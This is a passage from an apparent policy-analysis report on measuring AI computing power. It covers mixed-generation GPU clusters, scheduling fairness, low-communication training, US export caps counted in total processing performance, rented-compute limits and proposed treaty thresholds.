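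*HARP* (2025) compares a mixed cluster with a uniform one. The mixed cluster had 93% of the uniform cluster's peak speed but sustained 82.7% of its training throughput, so its utilisation was about 89% of the uniform cluster's. In a different pair of clusters, the mixed one was faster because it had more total memory.

It can also help to give different chips different kinds of work. In a mixture-of-experts model, Nvidia's V100 runs the experts about as fast as the newer A40, but it is much slower at attention, the step in which the model relates each word to the others. *HeterMoE* (2025) describes a system that uses this difference. With it, two A40s and two V100s reached 95% of the speed of four A40s on average, and were 1.66 times as fast as four V100s. No single conversion weight between the two chips could predict both results, because the V100's speed relative to the A40 depends on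 which part of the model it runs.

Chips from different makers can also share a job. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports that a mixed set-up reached 98.2% of the throughput of an Nvidia-only machine on one model and 94.4% on another. That was only 0.9% and 2.3% faster than an AMD-only machine. This is good evidence that the two makers' chips can communicate efficiently, but their speeds were too similar to provide much evidence about stragglers, the slow chips that hold up the rest.

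*HETHUB* (2024) describes training Llama 2 models on up to 768 accelerators, a sixth from AMD and the rest from another maker. Chips of the same type split the data and layers among themselves, and the pipeline ran between the two groups over an ordinary 25-gigabit network.

Elon Musk said in July 2025 that xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis had 230,000 GPUs for training, including 30,000 GB200s. If the rest were H100s and H200s, the site would have had about 275,000 H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, but a single job that gave every GPU an equal share would have run at the speed of 230,000 H100s. The loss is only 16% because GB200s were a small minority of the chips. Musk did not say whether any one job used both generations.

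### Gang scheduling

Schedulers for shared clusters mostly avoid mixing generations within a job. Part of the reason is that training jobs are gang-scheduled, which means a job can start only when all the GPUs it requested are free at once (Mohan, Phanishayee and colleagues, 2021, *Synergy*). If a job needs 1,200 chips and 1,100 are free, it can't use any of them. The scheduler can assign them to smaller jobs, but then the large job may wait a long time for 1,200 to be free together.

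Synergy is a scheduler from Microsoft Research that adjusts how much processor time and memory each training job gets alongside its GPUs. Its main design is for clusters whose GPUs are all alike. An appendix extends it to mixed clusters and adds a rule that no job may span two types of machine in the same round, though a job may move from one type to another between rounds. Mohan and colleagues say they added the rule because running one job across GPU generations at the same time is operationally difficult.

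The measurements above suggest that one of those difficulties is the time it takes to plan how to divide each job over each combination of chips. ETH needed more than 200 seconds to plan a 13-billion-parameter run, while a Synergy round lasts about five minutes. That planning time is trivial for a run that lasts a month, but a scheduler that reassigns jobs every five minutes could spend most of each round on it. Mohan and colleagues add that Microsoft's production clusters have thousands of accelerators of one type, and that users there choose a specific type for each job. With that many identical chips, there is less reason to mix types.

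In a smaller cluster, requiring each job to run on a single chip generation can keep a large job from running. With 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones, a job that needs 1,200 chips can't run, although the cluster has 2,000. Synergy's method can also leave some GPUs unused after it places the jobs at the front of the queue, so it repeats the calculation for the jobs behind them.

Gang scheduling also reduces what groups can gain by trading. Suppose the image and language groups each have a single job that needs 1,000 chips of one type. In any round, one job runs on the old chips and the other on the new ones, so the groups can only choose how often to swap.

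| Share of rounds in which the image job has the new chips | Image group's average speed | Language group's average speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A quarter | 1,125 | 2,500 |
| Half | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| All | 1,500 | 1,000 |

If each group had half of each generation, their speeds would be 1,250 and 2,000. Swapping every other round only matches this equal split, and any other timetable leaves one group worse off. Gavel's 11% gain for both groups depended on the image group using old and new chips at the same time. A single job can't do that, so the gain disappears.

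### Sharing fairly when jobs are whole

The proofs that DRF has four good properties assume that users can run fractions of a task. *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) analyzes what happens when they can't. In its model, a user values an allocation by the number of complete tasks it can support, so half the chips a task needs have no value to that user.

When jobs cannot be split, envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency can conflict. If two users each have a job that needs the whole cluster, the efficient choice is to run one job, and the user whose job is not run will envy the other.

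Strategy-proofness is no easier to keep. Suppose a cluster has 2,000 identical chips and two groups each have jobs that need 1,001. Only one job fits, so one group gets it and the other gets nothing. Now the losing group claims that its jobs need only 1,000 chips:

1. Half the cluster would be enough for one such job, so the sharing incentive entitles the group to 1,000 chips.
2. The remaining 1,000 chips are too few for the honest group's job.
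3. The lying group says it could use them for a second job, so Pareto efficiency requires the scheduler to hand them over.
4. The lying group now holds all 2,000 chips and runs its real job.

No allocation rule can combine strategy-proofness, the sharing incentive and Pareto efficiency when tasks cannot be split, even if all the chips are identical. The earlier proof of this conflict needed two generations of chips with different speed-ups.

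Parkes and colleagues then relax envy-freeness to envy-freeness up to one bundle, where a bundle is everything one task needs. A user may envy another's allocation, but the envy must disappear if one of the envious user's bundles is removed from that allocation. No rule can meet even this weaker standard while also being strategy-proof and Pareto efficient. If two groups share 1,500 chips and their jobs need 500 each, one group runs two jobs and the other runs one. The group with one job can claim that its jobs need only 250 chips, and the rule would then have to give it 1,000, enough for two jobs.

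If managers give up strategy-proofness, they can have the other three properties: Pareto efficiency, the sharing incentive and envy-freeness up to one bundle. The rule that achieves this, SequentialMinMax, assigns one task at a time. At each step it calculates what the largest dominant share in the cluster would be if each user in turn got the next task, and gives the task to the user for whom that maximum is smallest.

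SequentialMinMax compares the shares that groups would have after receiving their next task, while ordinary DRF compares their current shares. This difference can matter a lot. Suppose group X has jobs that need 1,200 chips and group Y has jobs that need 500, on a cluster of 2,000 identical chips. Ordinary DRF starts one job for each group, whichever goes first, and leaves 300 chips idle. Y would be better off with a private half of the cluster, where it could run two jobs. SequentialMinMax starts two jobs for Y first, because they bring Y's share to only 1,000 chips, while one job for X would bring X's share to 1,200. X's job then no longer fits, so Y gets two more jobs.

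So Y runs four jobs and X runs none. This allocation satisfies the sharing incentive, because X couldn't have run its job on half the cluster either. It also satisfies envy-freeness up to one bundle. But X is unlikely to think it fair, and a group training one large model is often in X's position.

#### Lotteries and turns

Friedman, Ghodsi and Psomas (2014), in *Strategyproof allocation of discrete jobs on multiple machines*, studied the more realistic case of many machines. In their model, the scheduler hands out containers, which are fixed bundles of resources on one machine, and users can't combine two containers to run a larger task. Psomas (2014) gives the results in detail in *Strategyproof Allocation of Multidimensional Tasks on Clusters*.

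Containers prevent the lie about 1,000 chips, because a group that receives two containers of 1,000 can't run a job of 1,001 in either. The impossibility still holds, though. Take one machine with 60 CPUs and 60 GB of memory. User 1's tasks need 15 CPUs and 6 GB each, and user 2's need 6 CPUs and 15 GB. The sharing incentive entitles each user to two tasks, which leaves room for one more task from either user. Suppose the rule gives the third task to user 1. User 2 can then get it instead by claiming to need 10 CPUs per task rather than 6. After two tasks each, 10 CPUs and 18 GB would appear to remain, which is too few CPUs for user 1's next task but enough for user 2's exaggerated one, so the rule has to give the third task to user 2. If the rule had favoured user 2 at first, user 1 could have gained the third task by claiming to need 10 GB per task rather than 6.

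Friedman and colleagues use a lottery to preserve strategy-proofness, Pareto efficiency and the sharing incentive, though the three properties hold only on average, before anyone knows the draw. They first count how many tasks each user could run with the whole cluster to themselves. Then they choose a lottery over possible allocations that gives every user, on average, the same fraction of that number, and makes the fraction as large as possible.

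In one of Psomas's examples, the first user could run three tasks alone and the second could run four. The lottery gives each user two tasks with probability 5/7, and gives the first user one task and the second user three with probability 2/7. On average, the first user runs 12/7 tasks and the second runs 16/7, which is 4/7 of what each could run alone.

A cluster that runs for months can use the same numbers as a timetable, with one allocation in five rounds out of seven and the other in the remaining two. Schedulers handle indivisible jobs in practice through this kind of time-sharing. Gavel, a scheduler by Narayanan and colleagues, counts a job that needs eight chips as using eight chips' worth of time whenever it runs, and suspends jobs only between training steps so that no work is lost. With X and Y, a scheduler could run X's job and one of Y's in half of the rounds, and four of Y's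 jobs in the other half. X would average half a job and Y two and a half. Both do better than with a private half of the cluster, where X would run no jobs and Y would run two.

Taking turns can be less efficient than dividing the machines. Psomas describes two users and two machines, where each machine suits one user's tasks. If the users take turns with the whole cluster, each runs 11 tasks half of the time, for an average of 5.5. If each keeps the machine that suits them, both run 10 tasks all the time. Time-sharing also delays everyone's results. A group that has the cluster every other week will take twice as long to train its model as it would with continuous access, which may matter more to it than its average share.

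### Training with little communication

A different response is to make pretraining easier to split. Ordinary synchronous training combines results after every step, which requires sending about as much data as the model contains. A model with 10 billion parameters stored at 16 bits is 20 GB, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 1 gigabit per second link. If a step takes 5 seconds to compute, chips at two sites joined by that link would spend 97% of their time waiting.

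In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method called DiLoCo that exchanges results much less often:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own data for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. The groups then share how much their copies have changed, and average the changes.
4. Every group applies the average to the starting copy, and the cycle begins again.

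In this example, groups that exchange results every H steps spend 5H ÷ (5H + 160) of their time computing.

| Steps between exchanges | Share of time spent computing |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 500 | 94% |

The original experiments used eight groups and 500 steps between exchanges, and the models were about as good as ones trained synchronously, but those models had at most 400 million parameters. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so some of the learning from each group is lost in the average. This loss generally grows with the number of groups and the number of steps between exchanges. Utilisation doesn't capture it, because the chips are busy the whole time.

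Later runs are much larger. INTELLECT-1, finished by the company Prime Intellect in late 2024, has 10 billion parameters and trained on about a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents that exchanged results every 100 steps. The company reported that its chips were computing 83% of the time when spread across continents, and 96% when all in the United States. Covenant-72B, from 2026, has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using volunteers' machines connected over the internet. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² operations and Covenant-72B about 4.8 × 10²³, which is about a twentieth of the EU's reporting threshold of 10²⁵.

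These methods also reduce the straggler problem, because a group of old chips could do 200 steps in the time a group of new chips does 500. In 2026 Google DeepMind described a version called Decoupled DiLoCo, which trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. It also combined two TPU generations in one run, with results as good as those from a single generation.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from 2025, Prime Intellect had contributors around the world generate rollouts on whatever GPUs they had, while a central cluster updated the model.

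Low-communication training makes pretraining somewhat easier to split, but the pieces are still large. Each group of chips trains a complete copy of the model, so the chips within a group still need fast links to one another and enough combined memory for the whole model. A company with ten sites of 1,000 chips could combine them this way if 1,000 chips are enough to train one copy at a reasonable speed, but 10,000 single chips in 10,000 places could not train a large model this way. The smallest piece also grows with the model, so a method that can split a 70-billion-parameter run between sites may not work for a model thirty times as large.

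### What a sum of chips measures

Adding up a holder's chips, even with perfect conversion weights, measures its capacity only for work that can be split. For work that cannot be split, the sum is an upper limit, and actual capacity can be far lower. The table uses the earlier example of a company with 1,000 old chips and 1,000 new ones. The second row assumes the same loss from mixing as in *HARP*'s comparison, which may not apply to other clusters.

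| What the company runs | Capacity, in old chips |
| --- | --- |
| Many small independent jobs | 3,500 |
| One job across both generations, with shares matched to speed | about 3,100 |
| One job on the new chips only | 2,500 |
| One job across both generations, with equal shares | 2,000 |
| One job that needs 1,200 chips of the same type | 0 |

If a job can use only one generation of chip, the sum overstates usable speed the most when the generations have equal total speed. A company with 2,500 old chips and 1,000 new ones that are 2.5 times as fast has 5,000 units in total, but such a job could use at most 2,500. With three generations of equal total speed, the sum would be three times too high. Distance between sites can increase the error further, so whether a rule should add up linked sites depends on how fast the links are and what kind of work the rule covers.

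Idle time also affects estimates of work done. Suppose an auditor estimates a training run's operations from the number of chips, their peak speed and the running time, and assumes a typical utilisation of 40%. If the company gave old and new chips equal shares of the work, the new chips were idle for 60% of each step, and utilisation across the cluster was about 23%. The estimate would be 75% too high, outside the 30% margin that the European Commission allows. Counting operations from the model's size and the number of tokens avoids this error.

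A cluster manager or regulator who cares about both kinds of work could record both the sum of all a holder's chips and the largest block that can run one job. For the company above, those would be 3,500 and somewhere between 2,500 and 3,100. The sum is the right basis for a quota that a group will use for sweeps or synthetic data. The largest block better indicates how quickly a holder could train one large model, but it is harder to check because it depends on the network and software as well as the chips.

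## Caps counted in chips and processing performance

Most caps on computing power add up all of a holder's chips, whether or not they could run one job together. The best-documented examples are three export rules that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued between January 2025 and November 2026. All three use total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed times bit length, but they differ in whose chips count and over what period. Those choices can matter as much as the unit.

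### 790 million TPP per country

In its final days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule (BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), which would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Buyers in 18 allied places, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could mostly avoid the licence by certifying how they would use the chips. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, stayed under the existing near-ban. Every other country had a cap of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027 combined. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap equalled 49,898 H100s.

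The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the cap as "50,000 advanced GPUs per country". Governments that signed security agreements could double it to 100,000 of "today's advanced GPUs". But the legal limit was set in total processing performance (TPP), so a country buying GB300s would have reached the base cap at 13,166 chips. A government that took the fact sheet literally and ordered 50,000 GB300s would have ordered 3.8 times its cap.

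BIS counted a chip toward a country's cap only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,400 and a density of about 3, so it did not count. A country at its cap could have kept buying H20s, which have more memory bandwidth than H100s.

How BIS would have counted over time is less clear. It described the cap as a limit on the installed base, which is a stock, and chips that a country lost, broke, moved elsewhere or resold would stop counting. But it also planned to track each country's progress by adding up the TPP licensed in a calendar year, which is a flow. Suppose a country used its whole allocation on H100s in 2025 and scrapped them in 2027. It could then buy another 790 million TPP if BIS counted the installed base, but no more if BIS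 kept a running total of licences. If the total restarted every January, the country could have bought the full amount in each of the three years.

Several channels lay outside the country cap:

- Any one buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H100s, without a licence.
- A company that passed BIS's security vetting got its own allowance in each country. This rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000.
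- Vetted companies from the allied group could build data centres in most of the world, as long as no more than 25% of their total TPP was outside the group and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their TPP in the United States.

In 2027, one vetted company could have held more than six times the cap of the country where it operated. BIS set company allowances about a year behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, so the allowances had to rise as clusters grew, while the country cap stayed the same.

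The percentage limits would have affected which chips companies sent abroad. An American company with 100,000 GB300s at home could place about 126,000 H100s outside the allied group and still be at 25% by TPP, although more than half of its chips would be there. (The 7% limit would make it spread them over at least four countries.) This is a reasonable result if the aim is to keep the fastest hardware in trusted places.

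SIA (2025), the trade association for US chip makers, objected that the quotas ignored cluster size and what the chips were for, and that they covered older chips too. The point about cluster size is a good one, because twenty-five companies with 2,000 H100s each would have used up a country's cap, although none of them could have trained a leading model on its own. The best reply is probably that chips can be moved after delivery. Twenty-five clusters in 2025 could become one in 2027, and a licensing agency can refuse a chip much more easily than it can track one afterwards.

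ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's commentary, predicted that a single allocation for every country, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", would be a compliance nightmare. The allocation comes to about one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 16 in the Solomon Islands. That is absurd as a quota, but it makes more sense as a cap on the largest cluster anyone could build, because the number of chips needed to train a model doesn't depend on a country's population. However, a small country whose allowance far exceeds its own needs could resell many of its chips.

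BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule on rented computing power.

### Half of what American customers bought

Since January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS has considered applications to sell certain chips to users in China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse. The chip must have less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 (15,832 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second) and AMD's MI325X (20,919 TPP) both qualify. TPP doesn't measure memory bandwidth, so without the bandwidth limit a designer could indefinitely increase the memory speed of a chip like the H20, which has modest arithmetic performance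 and very fast memory.

The rule also limits quantity. In the preamble, BIS says the number of units of a product shipped to China and Macau can be no more than 50% of the number shipped to American customers. The regulation itself applies the 50% limit to aggregate TPP. The two versions agree for a single chip model because every unit has the same TPP.

The preamble's cap, counted in chips, and the regulation's cap, counted in TPP, could differ if an exporter pooled several models. Suppose American customers have bought 100,000 H200s and 100,000 of a slower chip with 5,000 TPP. Half of the units is 100,000 chips, so under the preamble the exporter could send China 100,000 H200s, which is 76% of the American TPP. Under the regulation it could send only about 65,800. The regulation compares "the same advanced computing commodities", which probably means model by model, so the difference may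 never arise, but the TPP wording is still safer.

Both sides of the comparison cover the period from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. The limit therefore depends on total sales rather than chips in use, so an H200 that an American company scrapped last year still adds to China's limit. The limit can't fall, but it stops rising when American customers move on to newer chips. If they buy a million H200s and then switch to Blackwell, the limit stays at 500,000 H200s while America's total computing power keeps growing.

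This makes the rule much tighter than a cap at "half of America's computing power", as it might be misread. It is looser in another way, because each product has its own 50% limit and Chinese customers can buy from several makers. The rule also covers only users in China and Macau. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have totalled 17.7 billion TPP, more than 22 times the old cap for a single country.

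### Permits counted in GB300s

Some recent limits use a named chip as the unit. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The country cap was gone by then, but Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration has continued to apply many of the Diffusion Rule's security and customer-screening conditions, country by country or deal by deal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to the Emirates unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities.

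Each company's 35,000 GB300s come to 2.1 billion TPP, 2.7 times the old cap for a whole country. A named chip is easy to picture, but "equivalent" is ambiguous, because a buyer who preferred GB200s could claim 35,000 of them by 8-bit speed or 52,500 by TPP.

Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that officials had drafted a worldwide licensing system with tiers in the same unit. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would get a fairly simple review, and buyers of larger clusters would need clearance before applying for a licence. If one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, the host government would have to give security commitments and invest in American AI. These thresholds are equivalent to 60 million and 12 billion TPP. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft the same month.

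### 12 million TPP of rented computing power

A company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them. ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of China's computing power is rented abroad, much of it in the Malaysian state of Johor, and that renting provides about a third of what Chinese companies could use to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

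The November 2026 rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, meaning the sum over all the chips involved. These customers are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The limit applies to those customers' access, so a site with 100,000 H100s stays below it if they can use no more than 757 of the chips.

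The table shows how many Hopper (H100), Blackwell (GB200 and GB300) or Rubin chips fit within this limit and two limits from the Diffusion Rule. The Rubin figures assume that Nvidia's advertised speed is all dense arithmetic.

| Limit | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 million TPP (rented access) | 757 | 300 | 200 | 60 |
| 26.9 million TPP (yearly exemption) | 1,699 | 672 | 448 | 134 |
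| 790 million TPP (country cap) | 49,898 | 19,750 | 13,166 | 3,950 |

Chips with the same total TPP can differ in 8-bit speed. At the limit, either H100s or GB200s can do about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per second, while GB300s can do 1.0 × 10¹⁸. A customer whose work is mostly in 8 bits would therefore prefer to rent the older chips.

Small differences in a chip's score can determine whether a whole rack is legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts a 72-chip GB300 rack at 3.9 million TPP, using the score of the B300, a slightly slower version of the chip. At that figure, three racks total 11.7 million TPP, just under the limit. Nvidia's figures for the rack itself imply 60,000 TPP per chip, which brings three racks to 13 million, over the limit. The higher figure seems safer to use because BIS bases TPP on the manufacturer's highest claim.

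The limit applies to the rate of computation, regardless of how long a company rents the chips. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds the limit, but one that rents 750 for a year does not, although the second company gets 39 times as many chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could do about 9 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations in a year.

BIS also applies an older test based on a tenant's share of a data centre's computing power, not the amount. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an existing licence requirement covers a data centre if a company of the kind the new rule covers is its exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. Only this older test would catch a Chinese tenant with 600 of a site's 1,000 H100s, because its 9.5 million TPP is below the new rule's limit. A tenant with 49,000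 of 100,000 H100s would pass the share test despite being about 65 times over that limit. If the share test were the only one, a tenant could avoid it by renting the same number of chips in a larger data centre.

#### Is the limit too low?

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold equals about 1 megawatt of H100 servers, or 0.4 megawatts of GB300s, far below the 10 megawatts at which BIS told exporters in May 2025 to examine a data centre more closely. ChinaTalk favours the low limit because it also catches large inference deployments, which a limit aimed only at training would miss. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional ten percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would delay China's frontier computing power by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

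How much the rule stops depends more on its exceptions than on its numerical limit. BIS does not require a licence for computing power that serves only commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos. According to ChinaTalk, the company that runs the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The same chips could later be used to train a language model, and counting them would not reveal the change. The rule treats such a change as a transfer that needs a licence, but this can be enforced only if someone notices the change.

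Another gap is that the rule covers only chips that leave the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent any number of chips in U.S. data centers.

### Counting only chips that work together

The 12 million TPP limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites whose connections, including digital ones, let them pool their machines and run as one system, sharing work and keeping the same data at each site. If an operator lets Chinese customers use 300 H100s at each of three sites, each site has 4.7 million TPP. The operator's suppliers need a licence only if the sites are linked, because the limit then applies to their combined 14.2 million TPP.

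An earlier US attempt used a physical test. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report any computing cluster that met three conditions:

1. The machines were in a single data centre.
2. Networking faster than 100 gigabits per second connected them.
3. Together they had a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

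Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold rather than a cap. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, with no number format specified. That is about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, 50,500 H100s at 8 bits, or 6,700 GB300s at 4 bits. At 8 bits, the threshold nearly equals the Diffusion Rule's country cap of 790 million TPP, which is 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

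An inspector can apply a physical test by visiting the building and reading the labels on the network switches, but companies can easily design around it. A company with 40,000 H100s at each of two sites would have had nothing to report under the order, however fast the link between them. Chips on a slower network wouldn't have counted either, although HETHUB's training runs across a 25-gigabit link suggest that such chips can sometimes work together.

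BIS's definition depends on how the sites are used, so it can cover both cases, but operators can change that use in software. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether regulators might count their computing power together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest. If operators take that advice, the rule will have been useful, because separated sites are much worse for training one large model.

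For other work the separation makes little difference. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites, each below the limit, and have 7,500 for hyperparameter sweeps, synthetic data or serving customers. BIS says the rule is meant to restrict computing power that can run advanced models as well as train them. At 8 bits, the weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters need at least 20 H100s, so each site could hold dozens of copies. If the concern is running models, the total across all sites, linked or not, would be a better measure.

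Low-communication training makes it even harder to decide whether sites count as networked. If a customer rents from two unconnected operators and exchanges results between the sites every few hundred steps, the operators have not networked the sites, even though the sites are training one model. BIS could argue that the customer links the sites, but the operators might not know about each other.

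### Limits proposed for international agreements

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed treaties that would cap AI computing power worldwide. Three of them limit how much computing capacity can be in one place. The paper distinguishes a lower level, above which a cluster needs a licence or monitoring, from an upper level, above which it is prohibited.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Prohibited above |
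| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 16 H100s | No limit on speed |
| Miotti and colleagues (2025) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

Miotti's levels are about 100 and 10,000 H100s at 16 bits, and Aguirre's are about 1,000 and 100,000. As with the executive order, the chip count depends heavily on the number format. Aguirre's upper level is 40,000 GB300s at 16 bits and under 7,000 at 4 bits, so a treaty would have to name a format or use a measure like TPP.

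These proposals also limit the total operations in a training run. Dividing the training limit by the speed limit gives the time a cluster running at the speed limit would need to reach the training limit. That time is 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, for both of Miotti's levels, and 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, for both of Aguirre's. A speed limit therefore gives inspectors time to catch an illegal run before it finishes. Aguirre's upper speed limit is also meant to apply when a model is running, to restrict how fast it can work.

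Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which would take 16 H100s about five years at 40% utilisation. They would monitor runs above 10²² operations, which the same chips would reach in 18 days, and this explains why the cap on chips is so small. Koopmanschap and Barten give a more general reason for low limits, which is that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model requires.

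The main objection is that nobody could find a cluster that small. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellites can reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is large and distinctive. At 1,000 H100s the cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. They cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. The sample is small, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

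Newer chips need less electricity for the same computing power, which makes clusters harder for satellites to find. If an H100 draws the same 1,275 watts as an H200, 10,000 H100s draw about 12.8 megawatts, which satellites can find reliably. About 3,960 GB300s match their 8-bit speed but draw 7.7 megawatts, which is below the range where satellites work well, even though the cap and the computing power are the same.

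A treaty could track chips from the factory instead of depending on finding small clusters. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think supply is concentrated enough to keep new chips under control, and that inspectors could halt production in the worst case. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million and can trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. Better records could probably account for much of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect roughly a million chips to remain missing. A limit of 16 H100s might therefore work for chips made after an agreement starts, but nobody could be confident that it held for older ones.

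### Four kinds of cap and one upgrade

To compare the designs, suppose companies A and B each have 10,000 H100s and are exactly at the same cap. A then replaces its H100s with as many GB300s as the cap allows, while B keeps its old chips. The cap could take four forms:

- A chip count of 10,000.
- A total of 158 million TPP.
- A ratio, where each company may have half the TPP of a third company, C, which starts with 20,000 H100s.
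- A power limit of 12.75 megawatts, measured at the servers.

The next table gives A's position after the upgrade, with B's set at 1. Training speed uses the roughly fourfold gain per chip in Nvidia's benchmark for a large language model. The inference column uses the largest gain SemiAnalysis measured at 8 bits, a factor of 65, so it is an upper limit.

| Cap | GB300s A can have | 8-bit speed | Training speed | Inference, at most |
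| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip count | 10,000 | 2.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Total TPP | 2,638 | 0.67 | 1.1 | 17 |
| Ratio, C keeps its H100s | 2,638 | 0.67 | 1.1 | 17 |
| Ratio, C also buys 20,000 GB300s | 10,000 | 2.5 | 4 | 65 |
| Power | 6,558 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 43 |

The chip count is the worst of these measures. Its defenders can argue that an inspector needs no technical knowledge to count chips, and that a treaty could name the model, as the Gulf permits do. But once someone wants to buy a different model, the parties need a weight to convert between the two.

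A cap on total TPP works well for training, where A is only slightly ahead of B. It is too strict on 8-bit arithmetic and far too loose on inference. A can also choose which new chip to buy. It could have 3,958 GB200s, which would match B's 8-bit speed exactly and might do up to 22 times as much inference. A's engineers would look for the chip that does the most for their own work per unit of TPP, so in practice the cap would be somewhat looser than any average suggests.

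The ratio is only as good as its unit, and the limit it sets depends on what C buys. When C upgrades, B's limit rises to 37,898 H100s even though B has done nothing. That suits a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival by a fixed factor. It is the wrong kind of cap for anyone who thinks computing power is dangerous above some absolute level, because the limit rises with every generation C buys. The ratio also requires reliable figures for C's chips, which C may not want to provide. The January 2026 rule avoids the automatic increase by comparing sales of the same chip, so C's purchase of GB300s would not raise the number of H100s that A or B could buy.

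A power limit gives A 2.5 times B's TPP after one generation and would presumably give it more after the next. Its big advantage is that outsiders might be able to check it from electricity records and cooling equipment, without entering the building or knowing anything about the chips. A regulator could lower the limit as chips become more efficient, but it would have to predict efficiency, and a company with old chips would have to switch some off each time the limit fell.

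All of this assumes that A's old chips disappear. If the regulator counts everything a company has ever bought, as the January 2026 rule does for sales to China, A can't upgrade even if it scraps its H100s, because they have already used up its allowance. If the regulator counts the installed base, A can sell its H100s and replace them with GB300s. The buyer then uses the H100s, so total computing power rises unless the buyer has a cap too. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company in a capped country could have sold its H100s to one of the 18 allied places, where no country cap applied.

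## Reporting thresholds counted in training operations

Caps on hardware need a rule for converting between types of chips. Governments that want to know about large training runs mostly avoid this conversion by counting the operations used to train a model, a number that in principle doesn't depend on the chips.

### Why operations look neutral between generations

Almost all the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. To multiply a matrix with m rows and k columns by one with k rows and n columns in the ordinary way, a chip does m × k × n multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about 2mkn operations. Suppose 1,000 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, pass through a 4,096 × 4,096 block of a model's parameters. That takes about 34 billion operations on any chip. At peak 16-bit speed, an H100 does them in 34 microseconds and a GB300 in 13.

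The same reasoning gives the formula of 6 operations per parameter per token:

1. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which is 2 operations.
2. In the backward pass, the chips work out how to improve the parameters. Each layer needs two more products of the same size, one to send the error signal back to the layer before and one to calculate the change to its own parameters. That is 4 operations.
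3. The total is 6, and none of the steps depends on the chip.

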